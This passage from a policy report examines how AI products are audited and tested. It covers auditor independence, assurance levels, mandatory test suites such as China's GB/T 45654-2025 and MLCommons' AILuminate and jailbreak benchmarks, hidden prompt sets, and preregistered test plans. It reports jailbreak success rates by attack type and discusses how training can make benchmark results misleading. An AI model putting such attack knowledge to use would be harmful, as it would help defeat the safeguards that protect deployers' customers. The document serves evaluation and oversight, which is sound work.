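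These terms make a bad result much harder to hide than an ordinary confidential contract would, but the companies keep some control. An agreed scope can leave out a weak spot, and a delay can leave customers using a product for weeks before they learn of a problem. Redactions are less worrying if someone independent has read the redacted text. Brundage and colleagues describe an earlier case in which METR read an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

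The hypothetical bank's customers learn little about its chatbot from any of this. An assessor inside Anthropic or OpenAI sees the model and the developer's safeguards, but not the bank's refund tool or filter settings.

### How much an audit can establish

The term "independent audit" can describe either three weeks of sending prompts or a year of work inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish between such audits, though their cost estimates are very rough.

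| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system, usually for a few weeks, and largely trusts what the company says | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's own tests, interviewing staff and checking that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas it didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
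| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds tamper-evident records, several independent teams and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which they expect an auditor to detect cherry-picked results. An AAL-1 audit relies largely on what the company tells the auditor, so a developer could meet the recommended minimum and still show only the tests that went well.

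The levels mostly describe how deeply an auditor looks, and even a thorough auditor can have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues require the auditor's funding to come from outside the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so, like Desai, they have a stake in the market they describe.

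Most deployers would pay far less than these prices to test a chatbot, judging by the small projects in Singapore's assurance pilot. But a deployer's auditor can still state its level of assurance by saying whether it ran the attacks itself, repeated a sample of the bank's tests or only read the bank's records.

### Comparing the remedies

Random assignment removes the client's choice of auditor more directly than any other remedy except an audit by the government. Its main drawback is that the auditor may lack the right expertise. A hospital's system for summarising medical reports needs testers who understand medicine, so the organiser would have to draw from a separate list for each kind of product. Random assignment also prevents an honest deployer from paying extra for an auditor known to be tough in order to make its results more convincing. Such deployers may exist, since Duflo and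 colleagues found some signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy earned higher fees even in Gujarat's old system.

Pooling the fees without assigning the auditors would achieve less. The bank could no longer withhold payment, but it could still give next year's work to another auditor. Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of funding, including insurers, levies on the industry and large business customers. Insurers have a stake in the audit's quality because they lose money if it misses a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, partly because there is little evidence outside Gujarat, but they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

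Accreditation would answer Desai's question about who is qualified, and a body that can withdraw it gives auditors something to lose. But accreditation doesn't change who hires the auditors. Gujarat's auditors were all certified and still filed false readings.

The body that oversees auditors also has to stay vigilant. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to supervise auditors after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. According to the trade publication CFO, researchers found that opinion shopping fell sharply from 2004 to 2006 and then returned to its earlier level. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's financial penalties fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million, the same year its chair was forced out. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Judging by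 the PCAOB's record, it might help but would probably not be enough by itself.

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client. It looks like the weakest of these remedies if the client picks the replacement, because a bank that must change auditors every three years has an acceptable reason to look for a more lenient one each time. Gujarat had a rotation rule, and it evidently wasn't enough. Rotation works better when combined with assignment, so that someone other than the client chooses the next firm.

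Public auditors would not fear losing clients. Hajda and colleagues estimated how much this might matter, using a model of how grant auditors decide. When they removed the recurring deterrents to giving a negative opinion, including the effort and the risk of losing the client, the predicted rate of negative opinions rose from 8.2 to 19.1 percent. They call this estimate speculative, and government auditors would still have to put in the effort. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they prefer not to concentrate so much power over AI in one institution. They favour private auditors under public supervision. New York City's weak enforcement of its bias-audit law supports their doubts about capacity.

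For deployers, the most promising arrangement is probably the one closest to Gujarat's, in which a public or industry body assigns and pays private firms from an accredited list, with occasional backchecks. Someone would also have to set at least part of the audit's scope.

### Whether there are enough auditors

Few firms have the skill to audit the most advanced AI developers, and even fewer have the access, which is a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist organisations. Many other experts own shares in the companies that need auditing.

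Scarcity also makes independence harder. A common rule in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor paid equally by the accord's six signatories, and by no one else, would get about 17 percent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a looser limit. They also suggest hiring recent employees of AI companies as subcontractors for narrow technical tasks, under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the client.

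The shortage is less severe for deployers. Testing a bank's chatbot for improper refunds doesn't require access to a model's internal workings, and every participant in Singapore's pilot got a specialist tester. The number of willing auditors also depends on the terms. In Gujarat, more audit firms volunteered for the new system than the researchers needed, because it paid better than the plants did. Even if only three firms can do the work, assigning one at random prevents the bank from picking the most lenient.

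Access is easier to arrange when the product is open to the public. An auditor could open an account at the bank and try to get a refund it isn't owed, without asking the bank to set up a test. The attempt might break the bank's terms of use, so the auditor would need legal protection, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for good-faith safety research. The auditor would face the same filter as any other customer, but it could not read the chatbot's instructions or check what happens when the filter fails.

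## Mandatory minimum test suites

Even an auditor that the bank had no say in choosing will test only what the audit covers. A minimum suite, a set of tests that every deployer in a class must run, takes the choice of tests away from the bank as well. One benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues suggested that safety benchmarks could put government regulations into practice and hold developers accountable in a way "not influenced by their own model development".

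### What a suite has to fix

A useful test suite has to specify every choice that can turn a fail into a pass. A rule requiring only a "test for leaks of personal data" would change little, because the bank could send five polite prompts, try each once, and have a lenient judge score the replies. Suppose a banking regulator wrote the following suite for chatbots that can act on customers' accounts.

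| Element | Rule | What the bank can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | All eight, and no others count towards the result | Drop its weak categories or dilute them |
| Prompt source | The regulator's hidden pool, with set languages and disguises | Write easy or harmless prompts |
| Attempt budget | Three tries at each goal | Report the rate for a single try |
| Judge | The regulator's, with published error rates | Loosen the scoring |
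| Sample size | 1,000 goals in each category | Pass a tiny test by luck |
| Configuration | The version customers use, with the same filters | Test with a stricter filter |
| Pass line | A true rate below 2 percent of goals in each category | Hide a bad category in an average |

At the 95 percent confidence level, this pass line allows at most twelve failures in each category. With three tries at each goal, the bank should expect about 15 failures in its best category, hate and harassment, and 488 in its worst, unauthorised actions. The chatbot would fail on hate and harassment alone nearly three times in four, and it has practically no chance of passing all eight categories. It passed the bank's own forty-prompt test about one time in nine.

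The suite can also fail products that meet the limit. If attackers reached 0.5 percent of their goals in every category, the chatbot would pass all eight categories about 98 percent of the time. At 1 percent, which is still well within the limit, it would pass them all only about 16 percent of the time. The regulator would have to use larger samples or accept that deployers need a wide safety margin.

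Errors by the judge are a bigger problem. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of acceptable replies, a perfectly safe chatbot would appear to fail on about 30 of every 1,000 goals, far more than the twelve allowed. People would have to check the flagged replies and a sample of the others.

### What the bank can still choose

The bank still decides when to take the test, how often to rehearse and which version to submit. It may also be able to argue that the suite doesn't apply to its product, as many New York employers did with the bias-audit law. If the rules don't require a retest after changes, the bank can pass the test and then loosen the filter.

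The bank also has some influence over the prompts. A regulator can't write a good attack on the bank's refund rules without knowing them, so the bank has to explain what its chatbot may do and up to what amount. The regulator could write templates, such as a request for a refund just above the limit, and fill in the figures from the bank's documents. The test would miss anything those documents left out.

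### Common Criteria

Governments have faced this problem before with computer security products. Under Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying such products, a vendor writes a *security target*, which lists the threats the product should resist, the functions that resist them and the assumptions about how customers will use the product. A licensed laboratory then checks the product against the security target. The vendor can leave out threats its product handles badly and still be certified.

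The alternative is a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for a whole type of product, such as firewalls. The US scheme eventually stopped accepting targets that vendors had devised themselves and required "exact conformance" to an approved profile. A vendor can't remove requirements or add its own to make the certificate look more impressive. In 2014, the countries that recognise each other's certificates agreed to limit recognition to evaluations that use jointly developed profiles or are fairly basic.

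A test can be undemanding even when the vendor doesn't write the requirements. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a certificate in 2002 under a profile written by the US National Security Agency. The profile was meant for well-managed organisations whose users were not hostile, and covered only casual or accidental attempts to break security. Many buyers had to worry about much more determined attackers. Profiles also take time to write, and a new kind of product may have none. AI products change faster than firewalls, so a regulator that relied on profiles would probably often be behind.

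### China's question bank

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, is the nearest thing to a national minimum test suite for AI products. It took effect in November 2025 and covers organisations that offer generative AI to the public, so it seems to include deployers that rent their models. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. That document was also for service providers carrying out safety assessments, according to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*.

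The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, such as inciting separatism or promoting violence. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations, and seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unreliable answers, matter for sensitive services such as medical or financial information.

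The provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it at least monthly. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. People score the answers to one such sample, and software such as keyword filters or classification models scores the answers to another.

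The size of the sample rules out most lucky passes, but the pass line applies only to the total. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the minimums for the individual risks add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20, or 1,130, and the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. Nine of the risks with a 20-question minimum could therefore account for only 180 questions, or 9 percent of the bank. A service that failed all 180 and no others would have a true pass rate of 91 percent, and would pass a random draw of 1,000 about 95 percent of the time.

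A larger question bank could make this worse. If a provider wrote 10,000 questions but kept to the minimum of 20 for each of the 14 smaller risks, the service could fail every question on those risks and still score about 97 percent. The standard calls for a representative bank, which this would hardly be, but its numerical rules set only minimum counts, not each risk's share of the questions.

The hypothetical bank's chatbot, with a true failure rate of 5 percent, would easily meet the 90 percent threshold with one attempt per question. The list also covers only risks in what a model writes, so a polite conversation that ends in an improper refund might not count as a failure under any of them.

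The standard does better on excessive refusal, because a model that refused everything would fail. The provider also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. Assessors sample at least 300 of each, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and no more than 5 percent of the second.

The standard's 90 percent test counts the model's output before any other processing. This prevents a provider from passing with an output filter that it later loosens. But a deployer that relies on such a filter for safety learns little from the test about the product its customers use.

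The rules are less binding than they look. The 90 percent line is in the main text, but the question-bank sizes and test methods are in an appendix "for reference". A catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) classes the whole document as a recommended national standard. But the document also says it supports official filing and registration, so a provider that needs to register may have little practical choice. CSET's introduction to its translation says it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry. Some of the companies the standard covers, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it.

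### MLCommons' hidden tests

MLCommons, an organisation with members from industry and academia, controls much more of the testing in its AILuminate benchmark. *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that the official test uses 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each of twelve kinds of hazardous content, and a private judge made up of several AI models. Companies have to run the whole test. They receive grades overall and for each hazard, but no list of the prompts they failed. MLCommons treats a system as a different one after any change, including to its instructions or the randomness of its replies.

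MLCommons also restricts what companies may publish. Its *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow them to publicise only official results, and require them to name the tested system, the language, the benchmark version and the date they retrieved the result. Companies may run the practice test as often as they like, but they can't advertise their best score from it.

Most of its grades are relative to a reference system. A system gets "Good" if it produces between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference, and "Poor" if it produces more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit, of 0.1 percent violating replies. Buyers can use the relative grades to compare products, but a bank can't use them to determine whether a "Good" chatbot is good enough to handle money.

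AILuminate uses fairly simple prompts. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of disguising them. They sent 264 prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards, to eight models, first plainly and then with jailbreaks. The average rate of unsafe replies rose from 11.1 to 18.7 percent, but the increase varied greatly by hazard.

| Hazard | Plain prompts | Jailbreaks |
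|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% |
| Privacy | 17.7% | 20.6% |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% |

With plain prompts, violent crime looks like the safest category by far, though this is based on only three unsafe replies out of 192. With jailbreaks, it is close to the average. Role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7 percent of the time, while encoded text and several other kinds succeeded only 12 to 15 percent. If a suite fixed the categories but let deployers choose the type of jailbreak, they could greatly lower their measured rate of unsafe replies by choosing weaker attacks.

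MLCommons chose the models itself, mainly by the number of downloads from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It gave their developers 14 days' notice. Since all eight models have publicly available weights, their developers could have prevented publication only if a licence or terms of use had prohibited benchmarking, and none did. Companies therefore couldn't choose whether to have a published result, a choice that even a strict suite usually leaves to them.

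The judge is the weak point because, compared with human labels, it missed 16.4 percent of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9 percent of safe ones. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, since even perfectly safe models would then have a measured rate of unsafe replies of 37.9 percent, and the actual averages were 11.1 and 18.7 percent. The replies used to check the judge were probably harder to classify than those in the benchmark, many of which may have been plain refusals. Readers therefore can't calculate the true rates from the published errors. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise, and they withhold each model's results by hazard until they can report a proper margin of error. A regulator would need a much better judge before it could ban a product for exceeding a 2 percent limit.

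### Schemes for products, agents and developers

Singapore's Starter Kit for testing AI applications is aimed at deployers. The 2025 consultation version recommended tests for four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The guidance is voluntary, so it gives deployers a sensible starting point but can't stop them from skipping a test.

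AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents, launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, third parties must test the agent for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. The harmful outputs include high-risk advice, offensive content and deception. Schellman, which carries out the assessments, says the assessments also cover data leakage, prompt injection and jailbreaks. The certification also includes an audit of policies and operational controls, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Testing every quarter limits how long a deployer can rely on an old result after changing the product.

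AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes a case very close to the invented bank's, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company restricts which tools the agent can use, limits the size or number of transactions and keeps records of every tool call. An independent tester then attempts unauthorised actions and access to restricted data. The report records the criteria for acceptance, but the financial institution decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The scheme therefore covers the bank's worst category, which the Chinese and MLCommons tests largely miss.

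The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. The code calls for rigorous tests and, in most cases, outside evaluators, but it doesn't specify prompts, a number of attempts or a numerical pass threshold.

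| Scheme | Who sets the categories | Who supplies the prompts | Who sets the pass line | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Government, with industry | The provider | Government: 90% overall | Formally nobody, but it supports registration of public services |
| AILuminate | MLCommons | MLCommons | MLCommons, mostly relative to a reference system | Nobody |
| Jailbreak Benchmark | MLCommons | MLCommons | MLCommons, mostly relative to a reference system | Nobody, but MLCommons picks the models |
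| Starter Kit | Government suggests them | The deployer or its tester | The deployer | Nobody |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Third-party testers | In AIUC's refund example, the institution decides | Companies that seek certification |
| EU code | The code, plus risks the developer identifies | Developers and outside evaluators | The developer | Developers that sign; the AI Act's own duty also binds non-signatories |

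None of the six would force the invented bank to run a fixed test in all eight of its categories. China's standard comes closest to a legal minimum for deployers, but it lets them write the questions. MLCommons controls the questions in its own test but can't require deployers to run it. A regulator could require deployers to run an independently written suite.

### Improvement where the test is

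Companies can improve a product to pass a known test, as carmakers have done. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, introduced a crash test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and ratings improved.

In 2016, the IIHS ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that all had a "good" rating for the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating for the passenger side. Three would have been acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the worst performer, a 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure intruded 13 inches further on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. Some of the vehicles looked the same on both sides but performed differently, so inspecting the structure could not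 replace a crash test. The IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year.

The driver-side test was still worthwhile because it made drivers safer, but the rating was a poor guide to how well the car protected the front passenger. An AI test suite could have a similar effect. If the bank's regulator tested only in English, the bank might add English examples to its chatbot's training and leave customers who write in Bengali almost as exposed as before.

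As one way to train a safer model, China's standard suggests building a bank of risky test questions, using it to improve the model, and then testing again. Fixing known failures is good practice, but the passages that describe this bank and the one for the 90 percent test don't require them to contain different questions. A provider that trained on the questions it later used for scoring would get a high pass rate that showed little about how the model handles new questions.

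Training against a type of attack can make test results misleading even when the test prompts are new. Three of the eight models in the MLCommons jailbreak test gave fewer unsafe replies to jailbreaks than to plain prompts. Maple and colleagues list several possible reasons, including that the models failed to interpret the disguised prompts or that the judge failed to interpret the replies. Developers may also have trained the models to recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contained. Such a model would be safer against known jailbreaks but might still give unsafe replies to unfamiliar ones. Testers could help identify it by putting harmless requests in the same disguises, because it would refuse those too.

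### Keeping the prompts secret

The bank can't train on prompts it doesn't know. AILuminate has a public practice set and a hidden official set, each with 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons balanced so that a system should score about the same on both. A large gap between the scores is therefore a warning sign of overfitting. If a system's true failure rate were 1.5 percent on both sets, the gap would vary by chance with a standard deviation of only about 0.16 percentage points, assuming independent prompts. A system that failed on 0.5 percent of the practice prompts and 1.5 percent of the hidden ones would almost certainly be overfitted to the practice set.

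But this comparison detects only memorised prompts. Because the two sets come from the same pool, training on one may bring real improvement on the other without helping against different kinds of attack. In the car example, a hidden driver-side test would still not have protected the passenger.

Hidden prompts also don't stay hidden for long, because the company under test has to receive them. MLCommons warns that prompts recorded during an online test can easily end up in later training data. Partly for this reason, it limited its jailbreak benchmark to models with public weights, where it could control who kept the data. Many deployers rent models that outsiders can reach only through the developer's service, so protecting the prompts this way can exclude the systems that most need testing.

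Rotation helps by replacing prompts that companies have already seen. Suppose the banking regulator has 10,000 goals in each category and draws 1,000 at random for each test. The bank will have seen 10 percent of the pool after one test and about 65 percent after ten (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so the regulator would have to retire used prompts or keep writing new ones. Software could write many of them cheaply, but somebody would have to check that they were real attacks and about as difficult as the old ones.

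The regulator should also limit the number of official attempts. Suppose a chatbot has no failures in seven categories and a true failure rate of exactly 2 percent in the eighth. It has about a 4 percent chance of passing the suite on a single attempt, but about a one-in-three chance of passing at least once in ten. Each attempt also shows the bank more prompts and more about how the judge behaves. Limiting each version to, say, two official tests would reduce both problems, but the bank could evade the limit by making a trivial change and calling the result a new version. A limit per product per year, with extra tests allowed after a documented fix, would be safer.

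Practice tests are harder to control. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, companies can run unlimited offline practice tests with an open-source judge, or use an online practice test with the same private judge as the official one. This helps an honest team find and fix problems before the official test, but it also lets a less honest one learn exactly what the judge accepts. MLCommons thinks companies have "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. That may be true of a voluntary benchmark, but a deployer that needed a pass to stay in business would have a much stronger incentive.

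Even when secrecy works, a bank that gets a poor grade without seeing the failed prompts can't easily tell what to fix, and it can't check whether the judge was wrong. The regulator could release a few failed examples from each category and then retire them. MLCommons keeps the full records for the jailbreak benchmark and lets authorised auditors and researchers examine them under controlled conditions.

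### Old attacks and changing versions

A suite can become outdated even if nobody leaks it. Some of the jailbreaks that MLCommons used were several years old, and its researchers couldn't always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. They thought newer models might be less vulnerable to these attacks. A modern chatbot could pass a suite of old attacks and still be vulnerable to current ones. The MLCommons benchmark also uses only known kinds of attack and sends each as a single message, so it doesn't test for attackers who change approach after reading the reply.

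Some categories also change. People invent new insults and coded language, so a set of hate-speech prompts gradually becomes less like real abuse. Li and colleagues note that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark, and researchers keep reusing old ones long after conditions have changed. A mandatory suite should have an expiry date, because companies that already pass it have little reason to ask for a harder one.

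Frequent updates to a test suite make its results hard to compare across versions. In an earlier version of the MLCommons jailbreak test, attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 7.6 points in version 1.0. The models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed, so the smaller increase doesn't show that models became safer. MLCommons forbids comparisons between official AILuminate results from different versions or languages. A regulator could keep a small hidden set of prompts unchanged for a few years to track progress, and replace the rest more often.

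### The cost to small firms

A fixed suite costs a startup about as much as it costs a large bank. China's reference methods require people to score at least 1,000 answers for safety and another 600 for refusal. At two minutes per answer, scoring takes about 53 hours. The company must also write 3,000 questions and update them every month. This expense would be minor for Baidu but significant for a company with five employees. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

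Sharing a suite can also save money. Ofcom's estimate for a first red-team exercise implies 1,144 person-days for eight categories. If about half of that work went into prompts and scoring rules that 100 banks could share, each bank's share of that half would be less than six person-days. The savings would be largest for common harms such as abuse and self-harm, and smallest for tests that depend on one product's rules. A regulator could also require less testing for low-risk products. For example, a chatbot that only gives branch opening hours doesn't need to be tested against 1,000 attempts to steal a refund.

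### A common floor and tests for the use

A test suite written for every deployer won't fit any of them very well. AILuminate, for instance, treats financial advice as a hazard but allows a full answer if the system adds a disclaimer that it isn't a professional and may make mistakes. With that disclaimer, the invented bank's chatbot could pass this part of the test while telling a customer which fund to buy, which the bank's own rules forbid. The jailbreak benchmark leaves out specialised advice, attempts to extract hidden instructions, and systems that use tools.

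Deployers therefore still have good reasons to tailor tests even where a suite is mandatory. A practical arrangement would have three layers. Every public chatbot would face the same tests for abuse, self-harm, help with crime and the extraction of hidden instructions. Every bank's chatbot would also face tests for false commitments, investment advice, leaks of personal data and unauthorised actions. Each bank would then add tests for its own product, such as a loyalty scheme that no other bank offers.

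The bank should report the layers separately, so that easy prompts of its own can't dilute its failures in the common tests.

The regulator also has to decide what happens when the bank fails a test it designed itself. If failure automatically kept the product off the market, the bank would have a strong reason to write tests it knew it would pass. It may be better to enforce the pass line strictly only for the two common layers, and to require the bank to publish the results of its own tests and fix serious problems. The bank could still choose weak tests, but it would gain less by doing so, and it couldn't use them to hide a failure in the common layers.

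## Preregistered test plans

A bank that adds its own tests to a minimum suite, or has no suite to follow, still picks its attacks, its judge and its pass mark. With preregistration, the bank commits to those choices before it sees any results by filing a dated plan with a registry. Once the results are out, anyone can compare them with the plan.

Suppose the bank writes in March that it will accept at most nine failures in 1,000 attacks, and reports seven in May. Researchers call this result *confirmatory*, because it tests a claim made in advance. If the bank also notices in May that its chatbot handles Bengali well, that finding is *exploratory*. It may be true, but the bank picked it out of many things it could have noticed, so it needs a new test.

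Testers can change a registered plan as long as they disclose the changes. For example, Gringras preregistered the scaffold study and later switched to a different main statistical model, but published a log of such changes.

Medicine adopted registration first. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000 and now holds more than half a million entries (Vaccaro, 2026). Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* proposes a registration form for studies of how AI agents behave. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a similar procedure for AI evaluations more broadly. They think it would be especially useful to small and medium-sized teams that build existing models into new products, which describes many deployers. They illustrate it with five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so nobody yet knows how deployers with a product to sell would behave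 under it.

### A plan for the invented bank

The plan below combines fields from several of these proposals. In this fictional example, the bank has already fixed the worst problems in its chatbot.

| Field | The bank's entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The version of 1 March, with the exact model and host, the full instructions, every filter setting, the scaffold and a refund tool limited to $50. Nothing changes until the test ends. |
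| Categories | All eight |
| Exclusions and reasons | Attacks hidden in images, because the chatbot accepts only text |
| Prompt source | A testing firm writes the prompts after the bank lodges the plan. One in five is in a language other than English, and half use a jailbreak. |
| Attempt budget | Three tries at each goal, because the bank locks an account after three hostile messages |
| Judge | Payment records for unauthorised actions. For the other seven categories, a named model with fixed instructions, which caught 180 of 200 known failures from older versions. People check everything it flags. |
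| Broken replies | Rerun once, then count as failures |
| Sample size | 1,000 goals in each category |
| Pass line | A true rate below 2 percent of goals in every category. This allows eleven failures for unauthorised actions and nine in each of the others. |
| Retest rule | At most two official tests of this release, with new prompts for the second. A test counts once it starts, even if the bank abandons it. |
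| Earlier tests | 23 practice runs since January, with their results |
| Publication | The plan on the day the bank lodges it, and all results within 30 days of each test, pass or fail |

The limit of nine failures follows from two other entries. The judge catches 90 percent of real failures, so a chatbot that fails on 2 percent of goals would have a measured rate of about 1.8 percent. In 1,000 goals, the judge would find nine or fewer failures about 1.5 percent of the time, and ten or fewer about 2.9 percent of the time. The bank wants at most a 5 percent chance of a false pass over two tests, or 2.5 percent for each, so it can allow nine failures but not ten. Payment records show every unauthorised action, so the same calculation gives a limit of eleven for those.

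A good chatbot is still likely to pass under these limits. If attackers reach 0.5 percent of their goals in every category, the chatbot has about an 88 percent chance of passing the first test and a 99 percent chance of passing at least one of the two.

The rule that an abandoned test still counts comes from *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI systems that carry out research. Every audit that begins uses up part of an error allowance set in advance, even if nobody completes it. Without such a rule, the bank could stop the test after the tenth failure and blame a network fault.

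The entry for broken replies closes a similar loophole by stating in advance how to count replies that are empty or cut short. Without that rule, the bank could pass a category with 14 failures by dismissing five of them as glitches.

The bank can publish its categories, numbers and rules, but it should give the sensitive parts of its plan only to the registry. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, lists material that evaluators may need to withhold, including attack methods that would help criminals and test sets that could leak into training data.

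### What happened in medicine

Heart disease trials provide evidence for preregistration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 were preregistered, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were preregistered, and two (8 percent) found such a benefit.

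Researchers had to name the main outcome of a registered trial beforehand. Twelve of the 25 trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so researchers might have reported success in nearly half of them if they could have chosen the outcome afterwards. That would have brought the success rate of the later trials close to that of the earlier ones.

But a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the drop, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, making it harder for a new treatment to add any benefit. The institute had also become more involved in running the trials. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, so Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift towards comparing drugs with effective treatments as the explanation.

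Their list of trials suggests another explanation for the fall in the success rate from 57 to 8 percent. Ten of the 17 early successes measured things like blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, which are usually easier to change than the number of heart attacks or deaths. Only about four of the 25 later trials had a main outcome of that kind. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but nobody can say how much.

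Registration also doesn't make researchers follow their plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial published in five leading medical journals over six weeks in late 2015 against its protocol or registry entry. It counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change. Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had discrepancies that needed a correction. The articles correctly reported 76 percent of the planned main outcomes and 55 percent of the planned secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without saying they were new.

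Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all 31 letters sent to them. All five journals were listed as endorsing the reporting guidelines that the articles had broken.

The project didn't judge whether the switches made treatments look better, and some were probably harmless. But it could find them only because the researchers had put their plans on record. A registry for AI tests would therefore need someone to compare each report with its plan, with the power to demand a correction. Checking a medical trial took one to seven hours. Checking the bank's plan should take less time, since most of its entries are numbers or settings.

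### Rehearsing in private

A drug company has to treat patients before it can see a trial's results, but the bank can run its whole test plan in an afternoon and register the plan afterwards if it likes the results. Carro and colleagues call this covert "post-registration".

Vaccaro's form is meant to prevent this by having researchers report their earlier tests, including how many prompts and models they tried. The bank's entry about its 23 practice runs serves the same purpose. Practice runs are legitimate, but readers need to know about them because the bank may have chosen its plan based on the results. A dishonest bank could write "none". Vaccaro replies that a false public statement is riskier than silence, especially if the tester must also share raw outputs. That is true if someone may later inspect the bank's records, but otherwise the risk is a weak deterrent.

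Carro and colleagues suggest letting outsiders comment on the plan before the test. If an auditor can insist on even small changes, such as a different mix of languages, the bank's secret results no longer match the test it has to run.

The bank could also register several plans in secret and reveal only the one that succeeds. Its old rule allowed at most two failures in 100 prompts. Under that rule, a chatbot that fails 5 percent of the time would have a 72 percent chance of passing at least one of ten secret plans, the same as with ten unregistered runs. According to Thomas and colleagues, the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the registry OSF makes registrations public after a delay. Publishing every plan on the day it is registered would be simpler for a deployer.

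Vaccaro argues that registration matters when experiments are quick and cheap, because those are the easiest to repeat until one works. Some economists disagree, arguing that registration is pointless when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Sharing the code lets others rerun the published version but doesn't reveal earlier versions. The argument for registration is stronger for a bank's tests, because outsiders usually can't rerun them at all.

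### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues describe a method for researchers who use a language model to label data. It restores the condition that makes registration work in medicine, which is that the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan.

1. The researcher settles the prompt, settings and analysis using current models.
2. The researcher registers all of this, together with a rule for which future models are eligible.
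3. When the first eligible model comes out, the researcher runs the analysis on it and reports the result.

A researcher who preregisters a test plan before a model is released can't tune the prompts to that model. The method therefore works to the extent that a prompt tuned to produce a false result on one model fails to produce it on the next.

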